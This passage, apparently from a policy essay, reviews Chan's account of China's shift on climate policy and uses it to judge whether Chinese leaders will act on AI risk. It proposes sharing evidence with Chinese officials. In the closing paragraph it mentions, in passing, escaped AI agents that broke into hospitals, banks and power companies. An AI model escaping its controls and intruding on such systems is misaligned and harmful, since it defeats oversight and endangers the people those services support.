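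Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, argues that Chinese leaders will act on large-scale AI risks when they see them as a danger to China, not as a foreign demand. China was a founding member of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988, but it resisted binding commitments for years. Its factories were short of electricity, and it argued that rich countries had caused most of the problem. Some Chinese commentators called climate policy a "low-carbon conspiracy" to hold the country back.

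Chan places the turning point in the mid-2000s. Twelve government agencies spent four years studying how climate change would affect China, and reported in 2006 that it already threatened the country's ecosystems and food supply. In 2011 clean technology became a core part of the Five-Year Plan, and talk of a conspiracy stopped, possibly with help from the censors. Chan thinks energy security explains only part of the shift, because a country concerned only with energy security would have kept burning its plentiful coal.

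Two weeks after Chan's essay appeared, the Global Times called Amodei's slowdown a Cold War playbook, much as earlier writers had dismissed carbon limits. Chan points out that Chinese officials don't have to expect superintelligence soon to worry about AI agents that attack Chinese networks.

In other respects, the climate parallel gives little reason to expect quick results. In 2007, a year after the national assessment, President Hu Jintao was still saying that developed countries should cut emissions first and that development was the priority for poorer ones. Clean technology became central to the national plan only four years later, and by then it offered China a huge export industry. AI safety offers nothing as lucrative, though some companies sell testing and guardrails. AI is also changing much faster than the climate.

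Still, Chan's history suggests where foreign effort would help most. Western officials can't commission a Chinese national assessment of AI risk, but they can share evidence that would belong in one, such as how escaped agents got into hospitals, banks or power companies, and which Chinese systems have the same weaknesses. Chinese researchers and the CAC could then make the case to their own leadership. This would be easier if Western officials didn't present the evidence in the same speech as a demand for tighter chip controls.
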